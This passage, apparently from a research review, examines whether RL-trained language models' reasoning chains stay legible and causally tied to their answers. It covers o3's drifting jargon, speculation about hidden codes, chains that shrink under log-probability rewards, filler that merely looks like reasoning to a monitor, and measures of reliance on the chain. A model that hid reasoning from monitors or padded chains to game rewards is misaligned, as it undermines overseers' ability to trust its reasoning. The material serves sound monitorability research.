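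"Marinade" was more common in science questions, where a model has little to hide, which is evidence against deliberate hiding. The steady growth in the use of "watchers" is evidence against a conflict between habits, at least for that word. Neither observation helps us tell whether the words are useful shorthand or drift, because both explanations predict that new meanings will spread during training.

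1a3orn proposed another test for shorthand. In human languages, a word's frequency falls in a regular way with its rank, roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(\text{rank}+b)^{a}}$$

where a and b are constants. If o3 is thinking in its odd vocabulary, those words should follow a similar curve. Words that do nothing, or that only clear the context, have no reason to.

Deletion seems a more direct test, but Jose, whose study of illegible chains appeared soon afterwards, pointed out in response to 1a3orn that a model's accuracy might drop simply because it is not used to working without those words. Jose suspected that the words are vestigial, in that their meaning contributes nothing, but that each one gives the model another pass of computation it can use. Schoen agreed. Lanham and colleagues had found that rows of dots gave their model no such benefit, but that model had not learned to write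 dots through reward training.

Jose's own data on other models are inconclusive. Jose wrote in a reply to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* that, across 100 chains for each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness were only very weakly correlated overall. On many individual questions, however, the more legible chains were noticeably more or less likely to be correct. The hosting problem could have affected these results too.

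nostalgebraist tried asking o3 directly. Given a string of its own favourite words, from "marinade" to "disclaim", the model counted letters, looked for synonyms and tried simple ciphers. Then it fell into a loop of the same words, wrote one 14-word phrase 14 times, added "(lol)" and carried on without connecting the loop to the phrase it was studying. nostalgebraist took this as a sign that the words carry no message, but admitted that the evidence was hard to interpret. Schoen objected that a model's inability to explain a word doesn't show that its reasoning makes no use of it. People can't describe most of what their own brains do either, so the objection seems fair, though 14 copies of one phrase would be a very inefficient way to compute anything.

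A commenter on 1a3orn's essay gave a more general argument for hidden codes. A model choosing among eight adjectives for a plan ("firm", "robust", "sound" and so on) could pass three bits of information (log₂ 8) to its later steps, and this would add up across a long chain. 1a3orn replied that those adjectives already differ in meaning, so a model would gain little by assigning them new meanings, and that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens patterns a model already has. That reply makes an elaborate secret code less likely, but a word like "watchers" could still acquire a narrower sense close to its existing one.

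The loops and the change in meaning probably need different explanations. Useless repetition or conflicting habits fit the loops well, and shorthand or unanchored drift fits the change in meaning.

### Whether drift is the default

In spring 2026, Schoen, 1a3orn and nostalgebraist debated at length online what happens to a reasoning chain when nobody puts pressure on its wording. Schoen argued that rewarding outcomes leads by default to at least some drift in meaning, but did not claim that a whole new language appears or that the drift would be hard for developers to prevent.

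Besides o3, Schoen's evidence included the readability problems DeepSeek had reported in R1-Zero and a remark in Meta's report on its Code World Model, a programming model. According to the passage Schoen quoted in the comments on 1a3orn's essay, gibberish usually lowers reward and declines early in training, but can increase later when some gibberish chains happen to succeed. This shows that reward can reinforce unreadable text, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

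nostalgebraist thought that o3 was the exception. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist describes typical o3 chains on hard science questions as odd but legible at first, then soon full of "vantage parted illusions". R1 and models from Google, xAI, Alibaba and several other developers seemed far more readable, including some that were more capable than o3. On this view the pressure for accuracy leaves the wording largely undetermined, and the result depends on the starting model and on details of the training. If unreadable chains were the default, nostalgebraist argued, somebody else would have produced them by following a simple recipe and not caring about legibility.

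Schoen replied that nobody outside those companies knew what pressure they had put on their models' reasoning chains. Rewarding readable wording, or fine-tuning on tidy examples, would make the chains look natural and hide the tendency to drift. Schoen therefore argued that a sudden improvement in legibility should make people suspect such pressure, and worried that treating it as a sign of better engineering would mislead researchers.

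nostalgebraist then raised what became the main objection. If an unreadable chain supports the theory, and a readable one only shows that the developer must have intervened, no observation of a released model can count against it. R1 had served both purposes: first its chains were supposedly illegible, and later their legibility was the result of DeepSeek's extra training. OpenAI's own intervention on o3's chains had also made them less readable, so one can't assume that hidden pressure always improves the wording.

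The force of this objection depends on how many developers apply such pressure. Suppose nine developers all have models with readable chains. Suppose also that only developers that apply pressure get readable chains if drift is the default, while 90% of developers get them under the rival view. If half of developers apply pressure, the probability of nine readable models is about 0.002 (0.5⁹) if drift is the default and about 0.39 (0.9⁹) under the rival view, so the observation favours the rival view by about 200 to 1. If 95% apply pressure, the first probability rises to 0.63, and the observation slightly favours drift. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of developers apply pressure, and the developers are not independent if they train on each other's outputs.

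The objection is therefore a good reason not to conclude much from a survey of released models. nostalgebraist accepted that it might apply to both sides and that the evidence could be too confused to use. A theory about the starting model has the same weakness, because companies keep that training data secret too. But if Schoen is right, meanings should drift when there is no pressure on the wording, and that can be checked in a training run whose details are public.

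1a3orn also argued that OpenAI may have trained its GPT-5 models partly on chains from o3. If so, the models inherited their similar vocabulary, and treating each one as a new case of drift would count the same evidence several times. 1a3orn considered "watchers" modest jargon, less of a new language than bored nine-year-olds can invent in five minutes. 1a3orn first suspected that the published excerpts were a tiny, unrepresentative selection, but accepted that the odd words were very common after looking at the frequency figures.

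### Later models from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's later models did not follow a steady trend. Schoen described the reasoning chains of newer GPT-5 models as much closer to ordinary assistant English and suspected that their wording had been under pressure. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, a report OpenAI published with the model in February 2026, included a new measurement by Apollo Research.

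| Model | Share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

The share for GPT-5.3-Codex is about 34 times that of GPT-5. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, so a translator could recover much of the meaning. They appeared more often when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. This language mixing is closer to what DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero than to o3's "marinade". Inheritance from o3 doesn't explain it well, since the two GPT-5 models in between had very little of it.

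Anthropic's Claude models were long the standard example of readable chains. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose's study of 14 models, rated them notably more legible than R1, R1-Zero and the Qwen model QwQ. The faulty host undermines the comparison with R1, and a second problem is that Anthropic had exposed some of its models' chains to the training signal. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened by accident in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It was at least the second such incident.

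Both sides found support in Anthropic's history. nostalgebraist noted that Anthropic said it had stopped deliberately rewarding chains by the time of Claude 4.5, and that these later models still wrote readably. Their training had begun with examples from earlier models, so a good starting point seemed to be enough to keep chains readable. But the earlier models' chains had been under direct pressure, so Schoen could regard the examples as passing on that same pressure through the training data.

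A newer model weakens the contrast between the two companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser, more full of jargon and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Another passage from the document, which Belshaw quotes in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, reports illegible reasoning in a few training environments with very long tasks. The model used invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis, then usually returned to normal language just before it called a tool or replied to a person.

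The sample Belshaw reproduces concerns a card game. It joins words with hyphens, marks bad outcomes with skulls and includes a German curse. But "K♣→t2" evidently means moving the king of clubs to a numbered column, and much of the text tracks which cards would take up limited space at the same time. Someone who knew the game could probably decode parts of it. Belshaw calls it compression rather than a language, and it looks more like useful shorthand than any of o3's loops do.

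nostalgebraist had said a few months earlier that it would be surprising if Claude ever became as illegible as o3. The system card does not show that it has, because the worst text came from a few environments during training, and the general description is only "somewhat denser". But very strange reasoning is no longer known only from OpenAI's models. The card doesn't isolate a cause, so it leaves open whether less pressure on the wording, longer tasks or something else was responsible.

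### The comparison that would separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would train two copies of the same starting model on the same questions with the reward

$$R=r_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,S(z)$$

where the first term rewards a correct answer and S(z) scores how closely the chain keeps to ordinary usage. One copy would have λ = 0, so that only the answer counted, and the other would have a positive λ. Researchers would then track the meanings of words in both, as OpenAI did for "watchers", and repeat each run several times to see how much depends on chance.

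If meanings drift only in the first copy and both reach the same accuracy, then drift without an anchor is the best explanation. If the second copy loses accuracy, the unusual wording probably helped the model answer correctly, though a badly designed S could also lower accuracy by penalizing good reasoning. If meanings stay stable even at λ = 0, then that starting model doesn't drift by default. Another pair of runs could start from a model fine-tuned on o3-like chains to test whether the unusual wording is inherited. Every run could also end with safety training to test whether it produces loops.

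DeepSeek's test of its language reward is evidence against the idea that a good starting model is always enough to keep reasoning readable, but Sullivan and Koller's comparison of Llama, Gemma and Qwen suggests that the starting model still matters. These experiments address only part of the dispute. Neither tracked changes in the meaning of individual words, and all the models were much smaller than o3.

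Such a comparison should also measure how much each copy's answers depend on its reasoning chain. Jose warned, in the discussion of 1a3orn's essay, that pressure on wording could make chains look more legible without making them more informative. Researchers could replace "watchers" with "graders" partway through a chain and let the model continue. If its answers stayed the same, the unusual word was probably just a label. If they changed, researchers could compare the effect with that of other rewordings to see whether the word had carried extra meaning or the model was merely reacting to unfamiliar text.

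## Log-probability rewards that shortened the chain

Kwiatkowski and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained small open models using the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward. The models' reasoning chains became shorter during training and almost disappeared when the reference answers were long. The researchers published their training settings, whereas the developers of R1 and o3, which learned from outcome rewards, have published only part of their methods.

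### The models, datasets and rewards

The researchers used Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, instruction-following models with about 3 billion parameters each. Two of their four datasets, MATH (about 7,000 competition problems for training) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000 mathematics problems), have short answers. The other two have mostly long answers and about 50,000 training examples each. NuminaProof pairs mathematical statements with written proofs, and Alpaca pairs general instructions with sample responses.

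The researchers compared six rewards on the short answers: the outcome reward, the probability of the answer, the average token probability, the log-probability, the log-probability divided by the answer's length, and JEPO. They dropped the outcome reward for the long answers because no simple program can check them. The baseline was supervised training on the reference answers without a reasoning chain.

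Besides accuracy, they measured perplexity, which is how surprising the reference answer is to the model. For an answer y with |y| tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y\mid x,z)\right)$$

and for a whole dataset they average the expression in brackets over the questions first. Lower is better. For the one-token answer to the pen question, perplexity is 2 after chain B, which gives the answer a probability of 0.5, and 100 after chain A, which gives it 0.01.

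### Short answers: similar accuracy, different confidence

The table gives Llama's results on MATH. The "likeliest answer" column shows accuracy when the model picks the most probable token at each step of its answer, and the next column when it samples its answer from its own probabilities. Chain lengths are in tokens and include formatting, so an empty chain counts as 5.

| Training | Likeliest answer correct | Sampled answer correct | Perplexity | Chain length |
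|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 327 |
| Outcome reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | 321 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 314 |
| Average token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 | 320 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 299 |
| Supervised, no chain | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 5 |

Every model with a chain solved about three times as many problems as the model without one, so the chains were useful here. The choice of reward made little difference to the accuracy of the most likely answer, but the log-probability reward lowered sampled accuracy by about 7 points and gave the best perplexity. The gap was wider for Qwen on DeepScaleR, where sampled accuracy was 25.8% with the log-probability reward and 38.6% with the outcome reward. The log-probability reward lowered perplexity from 13.1 before training to 1.8, while the outcome reward raised it to 34.9.

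These differences arise because the log-probability reward heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a model has narrowed many questions down to two candidate answers, and the one it ranks first is right 60% of the time. A cautious policy that gives the first answer a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4 earns an average log-probability of −0.67, while a confident policy that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 earns −1.85. Under the plain probability reward, the confident policy earns more, 0.60 against 0.52. These averages are also the policies' accuracies when the answer is sampled. When the model instead gives its most likely answer, both policies are right 60% of the time.

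Part of the perplexity gap comes from scoring each question after a single chain. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged the answer's probability over 32 chains before computing perplexity, the perplexity of the model trained on plain probability fell from 7.1 to about 3.7, which is still higher than that of a model trained with no chain.

The log-probability reward shortened the chains early in training, and then they lengthened again. On MATH, Llama's chains ended slightly shorter than they had started, while Qwen's went from 222 tokens to 381. On DeepScaleR, Llama's went from 355 tokens to 437. The outcome and plain probability rewards did not cause this initial shortening.

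### Long answers: the chain disappears

On NuminaProof the chains shrank and did not recover.

| Training | Llama chain length | Llama perplexity | Qwen chain length | Qwen perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 474.0 | 3.62 | 225.6 | 3.27 |
| Log-probability | 9.1 | 3.04 | 5.3 | 2.77 |
| JEPO | 34.1 | 3.04 | 14.1 | 2.78 |
| Average token probability | 9.1 | 3.05 | 10.0 | 2.78 |
| Probability | 469.6 | 3.62 | 225.2 | 3.27 |
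| Supervised, no chain | 5.0 | 3.04 | 5.0 | 2.77 |

Without the formatting, Llama's chain was about four tokens long, and the model's perplexity matched that of the model trained with no chain. Once the chain is gone, training can improve only the answer term, so it becomes ordinary supervised learning. Averaging over 32 chains instead of one left Llama's score unchanged to four decimal places, so it hardly mattered which remaining tokens the model sampled. Llama's chains also shrank on Alpaca, from 134 tokens to 14.

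The plain probability reward preserved the chains on NuminaProof only because the model learned almost nothing. At Llama's average score, the probability of reproducing a 200-token proof is about 10⁻¹¹² before training and about 10⁻⁹⁷ after supervised training. The log-probability rises by 35, but the plain probability rises by less than 10⁻⁹⁶, which is far too little to train on. On Alpaca, the same reward shortened the chains. Llama's fell to 59 tokens while its perplexity got worse, and Qwen's fell from 84 tokens to 17. Some Alpaca answers may be short enough for their probabilities to affect training.

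### Why short chains earned more

Kwiatkowski and colleagues cannot fully explain these changes, but they found a possible trigger. Before training, the model gave the reference answer a higher probability directly after the question than after a chain it had written. They suggest that the model was not used to having a chain between the question and the answer.

They also took 100 questions from a dataset, sampled 1,000 chains per question from the starting model, and correlated chain length with the answer's log-probability. On both MATH and NuminaProof, longer chains for the same question tended to make the answer less probable. Training compares each chain only with others for the same question, so it reinforced the shorter ones.

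Pooling the chains from all the NuminaProof questions hides this effect and even gives a slightly positive correlation between length and log-probability. For example, suppose one question has chains of 200 and 400 tokens with log-probabilities of −100 and −110, and another has chains of 400 and 600 tokens with log-probabilities of −50 and −60. Length and log-probability are positively correlated across the four chains, even though the longer chain for each question has the lower log-probability.

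For plain probability on MATH, the average correlation within a question was slightly positive, so there was no initial pressure to shorten. Small values differ very little in plain probability, so it can favour long chains where log-probability favours short ones. In an invented example, a short chain leaves the model guessing, with a probability of 0.05 for the right answer. Of three long chains, one reaches the right answer and gives it a probability of 0.9, while the other two reach a wrong answer and give the right one only 0.000001. The long chains average 0.30 in plain probability, compared with 0.05 for the short chain. In log-probability they average −9.2, compared with −3.0 for the short chain, because the two confident failures outweigh the success.

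This may also help explain the recovery on short answers. The answer term teaches the model to be less confident after a doubtful chain, so failures lower the reward less. The reward can then reflect the benefit of working through a problem, which is absent on tasks the model solves equally well without a chain.

Long reference answers have a further problem, which *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) describes as dilution. Only some of their tokens, sometimes fewer than 10%, depend on the reasoning, and the rest are routine wording. Suppose a chain raises the probability of one decisive token from 0.10 to 0.50, a gain of 1.6 in log-probability. If it also lowers the log-probability of 190 routine tokens by 0.01 each, the total loss is 1.9, and the chain gets a lower reward than an empty one. To counter this, the paper gives more weight to the answer tokens whose probability varies most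 from one chain to another.

### Attempts to keep the chain

Kwiatkowski and colleagues first tried adding a KL penalty to the runs on long answers. A strong enough penalty kept the chains at a reasonable length, but the reference answers became less probable as the penalty increased.

They also tried a length reward, which subtracts a fixed amount r for every token by which the chain falls short of a threshold:

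$$R_{\text{length}}(z)=r\cdot\min\{|z|-\ell_0,\,0\}$$

Here |z| is the chain's length and ℓ₀ is the threshold, which they set to values from 100 to 500 tokens. They chose r to cancel what the model had gained by shortening its chains early in training. For example, if the reward had risen by 30 while the chains shrank by 300 tokens, r would be 0.1, and a chain 200 tokens under the threshold would have its reward cut by 20. This penalty also preserved length but made the answers worse.

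The third attempt was a warm start. The researchers collected chains from the original model and trained it to predict the reference answers after them, without training it on the chains themselves. When they applied the log-probability reward, the chains settled at 100 to 200 tokens. This suggests that part of the original problem was the model's unfamiliarity with chains. But perplexity was only as good as it was after training with no chain, so the remaining chains gave no measurable benefit.

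Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* that a length reward can also lead a model to pad its chains with useless text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with outcome rewards to answer yes-or-no questions about whether content at Netflix met its guidelines. On one task, about sensitive queries, chains fell from about 300 tokens to 170. With only two options, a guess has a good chance of being right, and the model learned that guessing earned as much reward as reasoning. Outcome rewards can therefore shorten chains too, although they did not in the mathematics experiments.

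Dong and colleagues tried three length rewards. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall, gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight, and runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Score | Chain length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.805 | about 300 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.749 | about 170 |
| Bonus for every extra token | 0.210 | 8,192 |
| Penalty below a target length | 0.760 | about 990 |
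| Length bonus for correct answers only, up to a target | 0.851 | about 980 |

The unlimited bonus produced repetitive nonsense up to the maximum length. The penalty for chains below a target length, which has the same form as Kwiatkowski and colleagues' length reward, produced coherent filler followed by a guess. For anyone monitoring the model, this filler is arguably worse than an obviously uninformative four-token chain because it looks like reasoning.

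Giving the bonus only for correct answers worked much better, although a lucky guess after a long stretch of filler still gets it. The higher score suggests that the model was doing something more useful than padding its guesses, but Dong and colleagues did not test whether its answers depended on its chains. The method also needs a way to check the answer, which a proof dataset lacks.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, changed the likelihood reward. They trained Llama and Mistral models on 200,000 general question-and-answer pairs. When the reward was the average probability of the answer's tokens, the Llama models' chains quickly became short and repetitive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to easy tokens, which make up most of an answer and dominate the average.

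Suppose an answer has ten tokens. Without a chain, nine easy tokens each have a probability of 0.95 and one hard token has 0.10. A chain raises the hard token to 0.50 but lowers each easy one to 0.90. The average probability falls from 0.865 to 0.860, so the reward is lower with the chain, even though the chain makes the whole answer about three times as probable. Wang and colleagues' best overall method weights each token by the negative logarithm of its probability without a chain. The hard token then counts about 45 times as much as an easy one, and the weighted sum rises from 0.67 to 1.57.

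With this weighting, the chains stayed long and a language model judge still gave them good quality ratings. The 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 56.2 across nine benchmarks, compared with 50.8 for the average-probability reward and 46.0 for supervised training. Likelihood training on general data can therefore preserve chains if the reward concentrates on the tokens that depend on them. But many of those benchmarks have short answers, and some of the largest gains were in school mathematics, so the result doesn't show that a chain helps with long proofs.

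### JEPO with much longer training

Tang and colleagues did get a better result on proofs. They used JEPO to train Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on about 52,000 proofs, and tested them on roughly 6,000 more. At both sizes, JEPO made the reference proofs in the test set more probable than supervised training with no chain did. JEPO was ahead after the same number of passes through the data and also reached a better final score.

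Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of training. Tang and colleagues trained larger models for about ten times as long, with 64 or 128 questions per step instead of 8 and a learning rate 25 times lower. JEPO itself may also help, because one good chain in a group can make up for several bad ones. In the smaller experiment, JEPO left Llama with the longest chains of any reward that improved the model's perplexity on proofs, but they were only 34 tokens long.

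When Tang and colleagues removed the answer term, the test score levelled off at a worse value. They suggest that a chain for a proof tends to be a high-level outline, so the model still has to learn how to turn the outline into a full proof. For a short mathematical answer, the chain already contains nearly all the reasoning needed.

It is less clear how much the outlines contributed. Tang and colleagues did not report chain lengths and judged the models only by the probability they assigned to the reference proofs. JEPO also trains the model to predict each proof after several different chains, and this variety could reduce overfitting even if the chains contained nothing useful. Replacing each chain with one written for another problem would help separate the effect of the chains' content from the effect of their variety. If the proofs stayed just as probable, the content could not explain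 the improvement.

### Reasoning inside the answer

Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two possible reasons why chains did not help with long answers. The first is that long chains are harder to train because it is difficult to tell which of their many tokens contributed to a good result. They note that this doesn't explain why only some rewards caused a dip on MATH, and that it implies the length reward should have helped. The second is that a model can reason internally while writing a long answer, but a one-number answer leaves almost no room for this.

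The visible part of a long answer can also do the work of a chain. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(y\mid x,z)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})$$

where y with the subscript < t stands for all the tokens before token t. When the model predicts the last line of a reference proof, it has already read every earlier line of that proof. A plan in the chain is useful for the first few steps, but after that the proof itself shows which plan it follows. The answer "8" to the pen question has no earlier lines to help.

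The model has this advantage only when it is reading someone else's proof. A model writing its own proof has to find the plan itself, so a chain might help it much more. Neither study graded proofs the models wrote, so equal perplexity is weak evidence that the models could prove theorems equally well without a chain. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest building datasets with answers of intermediate length to see where chains stop helping.

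The information a reader loses when the chain disappears depends on the task. A proof has to state its own steps, so the reader can still check the argument but can't see how the model found it. But when a model recommends one of three laptops, it may describe that laptop fluently and never mention why it rejected the others.

The translators' messages and o3's chains became harder to read but remained long enough to study, whereas here the same kind of pressure removed the text. Penalizing strange wording would not have prevented this, since a four-token chain may contain nothing strange. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the chains' length but not their legibility or faithfulness, so either could have changed undetected in the 299-token chains that survived on MATH. The accuracy figures show that having a chain helped on those problems, but finding out which steps the answers relied on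 would require cutting or altering the chains.

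## Forty puzzle tasks: accuracy rose, reliance on the chain often did not

Yu and colleagues made cuts of this kind in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026). They trained small open models with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle and tested the reasoning chains before and after. Training made the models more accurate, but on nearly half of the kinds it also made the answer depend less on the chain.

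### How to score a chain

Their measure of reliance is causal importance, the truncation score that averages over a cut after every token. If pₖ is the probability of the model's answer when it has only the first k of the chain's T tokens, the score is

$$\text{causal importance}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It treats each probability as a yes-or-no outcome (this answer or any other) and compares both with their midpoint m:

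$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}$$

With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for equal probabilities to 0.69 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose that Clara's chain for the pen question comes in four pieces, and count each piece as one token to keep the sum short.

| Part of the chain kept | Probability of 8 | Divergence from the full chain |
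|---|---|---|
| "4 pens" | 0.1 | 0.368 |
| "4 pens cost 12 dollars" | 0.5 | 0.102 |
| "4 pens cost 12 dollars, and 20 − 12" | 0.9 | 0 |
| The full chain | 0.9 | 0 |

The average is 0.12. Ignatius, who works out the answer internally, gives 8 a probability of 0.9 after every cut, so his chain scores 0.

For sufficiency, the separate model that reads the chain (the verifier) is OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Its instructions are to follow the chain exactly, add no outside knowledge, and report if it finds no answer. If z′ is the chain with the answer deleted, and ŷ is the verifier's answer with or without the question x, the score is

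$$\text{sufficiency}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat y(x,z')=\hat y(z')\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Clara's chain becomes "4 pens cost 12 dollars, and 20 − 12 =". The verifier gets 8 from this with or without the question, so the chain scores 1. A second chain is "multiply the price by the number of pens, then subtract the total from the note". The verifier gets 8 from this only with the question, because the chain contains no numbers, so it scores 0. The average score of the two chains is 0.5.

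### Better answers after emptier chains

The puzzles come from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 tasks in which a program scores each answer. Yu and colleagues chose 40 that Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, could already solve some of the time, and trained it on 20,000 examples of each. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so most cuts to the chains on those tasks barely changed the probability of the answer.

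Tasks whose chains scored poorly at the start mostly still scored poorly at the end. The rank correlation between starting and final scores was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

One of the tasks gives the model a small grid of digits and a list of operations to perform on it, such as mirroring it or removing a row. In one chain produced after outcome-reward training, the model says it will go step by step, then lists the operations (remove the third column, replace all 8s with 6s, and so on) without writing out a grid. The model can still become more accurate on this task, but a reader of the chain learns only what the question asked for. In a geometry task, by contrast, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines cross, and both its accuracy and its reliance on the chain rose.

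The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 3B, which produced the worst chain. After training, its chain for futoshiki, a number puzzle, was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text in its instructions. This resembles the four-token chains left by the log-probability reward. Longer chains generally scored higher on both causal importance and sufficiency. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, length had a correlation of 0.70 with causal importance and 0.59 with sufficiency. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* similarly found that its models were easier to monitor when they wrote longer chains.

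Yu and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to solve many of the puzzles without its chain. To check, they trained another copy on each task the same way, but made it answer immediately after the question. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the copy with a chain had a final accuracy on average 0.053 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) than the copy without one. On tasks where at least one score ended high, the copy with a chain finished 0.18 higher.

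This control makes the truncation results much more convincing. A low score alone might mean that the model uses only the opening of its chain. If the model does equally well with no chain, it didn't need the opening either.

The form of the answers may explain part of the result. The researchers later singled out eight tasks on which both scores were close to zero, and in five of them the answer is a grid. A model writes a grid one token at a time and can do a little of the work at each token, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggested for long proofs. The other three tasks have short answers (a count of binary digits, the result of binary arithmetic, and a move in Go), so this can't be the whole explanation.

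Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. A very large gain probably means the model could hardly do the task at first and had to find a method that worked in writing. The 50-point threshold is approximate. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 0.11 to 0.56, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

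Results for other model sizes were mixed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model generally improved in sufficiency, but its causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks. It apparently learned to write clearer chains but did not always rely on them.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a similar split between how useful a chain is to a monitor and how much the model relies on it. They trained two models with outcome rewards and had another model, the monitor, read the chains for signs that, for example, a hint had changed the answer. Their score multiplies the share of such cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% scores 0.60.

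In the first 300 training steps, the score rose by as much as 0.17 with instruction-following training and 0.11 with mathematics training. Over the next 500 steps, it rose only another 0.03 with instruction-following training and fell by 0.04 with mathematics training. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt. Stronger reliance on the chain does not explain the gains, and higher scores often went with less attention from the answer to the chain.

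### Expert chains and extra rewards

The chains may have been empty because the model almost never wrote a good one for the reward to reinforce. To test this, Yu and colleagues took the eight tasks with scores near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, explain its solutions as if to a student. They fine-tuned the small model on these explanations, without the final answers, and then applied the usual outcome reward. The table gives approximate scores at the end of training.

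| Expert chains used | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without expert chains, but reached 0.5 to 0.63 with larger sets of them. After fine-tuning on 64 examples and then reward training, the model wrote a chain for one grid puzzle that a reader can check step by step. It reverses the rows 8 5 5 and 7 6 4 to get 5 5 8 and 4 6 7, then keeps the last two columns, which leaves 5 8 and 6 7.

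Both scores kept rising during the reward training that followed, so outcome rewards do not inevitably make reasoning chains useless. When the model started with chains that helped it, the same reward reinforced them. However, some of the accuracy gain may come from methods learned from the stronger model, and a frontier developer may have no stronger model to use.

The other remedy needs no expert. The researchers added one of their two measures to the reward:

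$$R=r_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\cdot\text{sufficiency}\qquad\text{or}\qquad R=r_{\text{answer}}+\beta\cdot\text{causal importance}$$

To save computation, they calculated causal importance from about ten evenly spaced cuts instead of a cut at every token. With α or β set to 1, training on either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy was about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three more runs with β = 0.8 improved more slowly at first but also matched the accuracy of outcome-only training by the end. The extra reward did not reliably help on tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right, because that reward contains no information about how to solve them.

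A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its chain, since the verifier would then have the question both times. Yu and colleagues rescored the chains with a stricter measure that deletes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. The scores still rose, so copying did not explain all of the improvement. The check is demanding because even a legitimate chain often has to quote the numbers it starts from.

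More specific chains did not always contain better reasoning. With α = 1, a wrong answer after a self-contained chain gets the same total reward as a right answer after a vague one. In one published example, the task is to find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. A model trained with the sufficiency reward calculates 10 swaps for each of two patterns, then answers −1. A model trained with the causal importance reward fills two lists with unexplained three-digit numbers and answers 557. Both chains are detailed, but neither would help anyone solve the problem.

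### What the scores miss

A chain that settles the answer early gets a low causal importance score even if the model relies on it completely. Suppose a 200-token chain raises the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 at its 20th token, and the remaining tokens check the result. Only the first 19 cuts change the answer's probability, so the score is 0.035. If the rise came at the 180th token instead, the score would be 0.33. By the researchers' threshold of 0.15, only the first chain has low importance, yet both full chains raise the answer's probability by the same amount. A single cut before the first token, as in *LIFT*, would give both chains the same score.

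Rewarding a model on this measure could therefore encourage it to delay its result. A long chain of filler that ends in a guess would score almost 0.37 if the model then repeated the guess as its answer. Measuring sufficiency would probably detect this problem, because deleting the guess leaves only filler.

Sufficiency has a different weakness, because a chain can score 1 even when steps are missing or wrong. One MATH problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. The improved chain instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5, so the answer is correct. A verifier following the chain would probably get 4.5 with or without the question, and the score would not show that the shape was wrong.

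The models were also small, and each training set covered a single kind of puzzle. This gives a model a lot of practice at one short procedure, which may make it unusually easy for the model to learn to do that procedure without writing out the steps. Frontier models train on a wide range of problems, many of them much longer, but they can also do far more than a 3-billion-parameter model can before writing anything.

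### Whether stronger models need their chains less

Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that, on many tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their reasoning chains than smaller models' answers did. This is likely because larger models can do more of the reasoning internally. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this ability is still growing.

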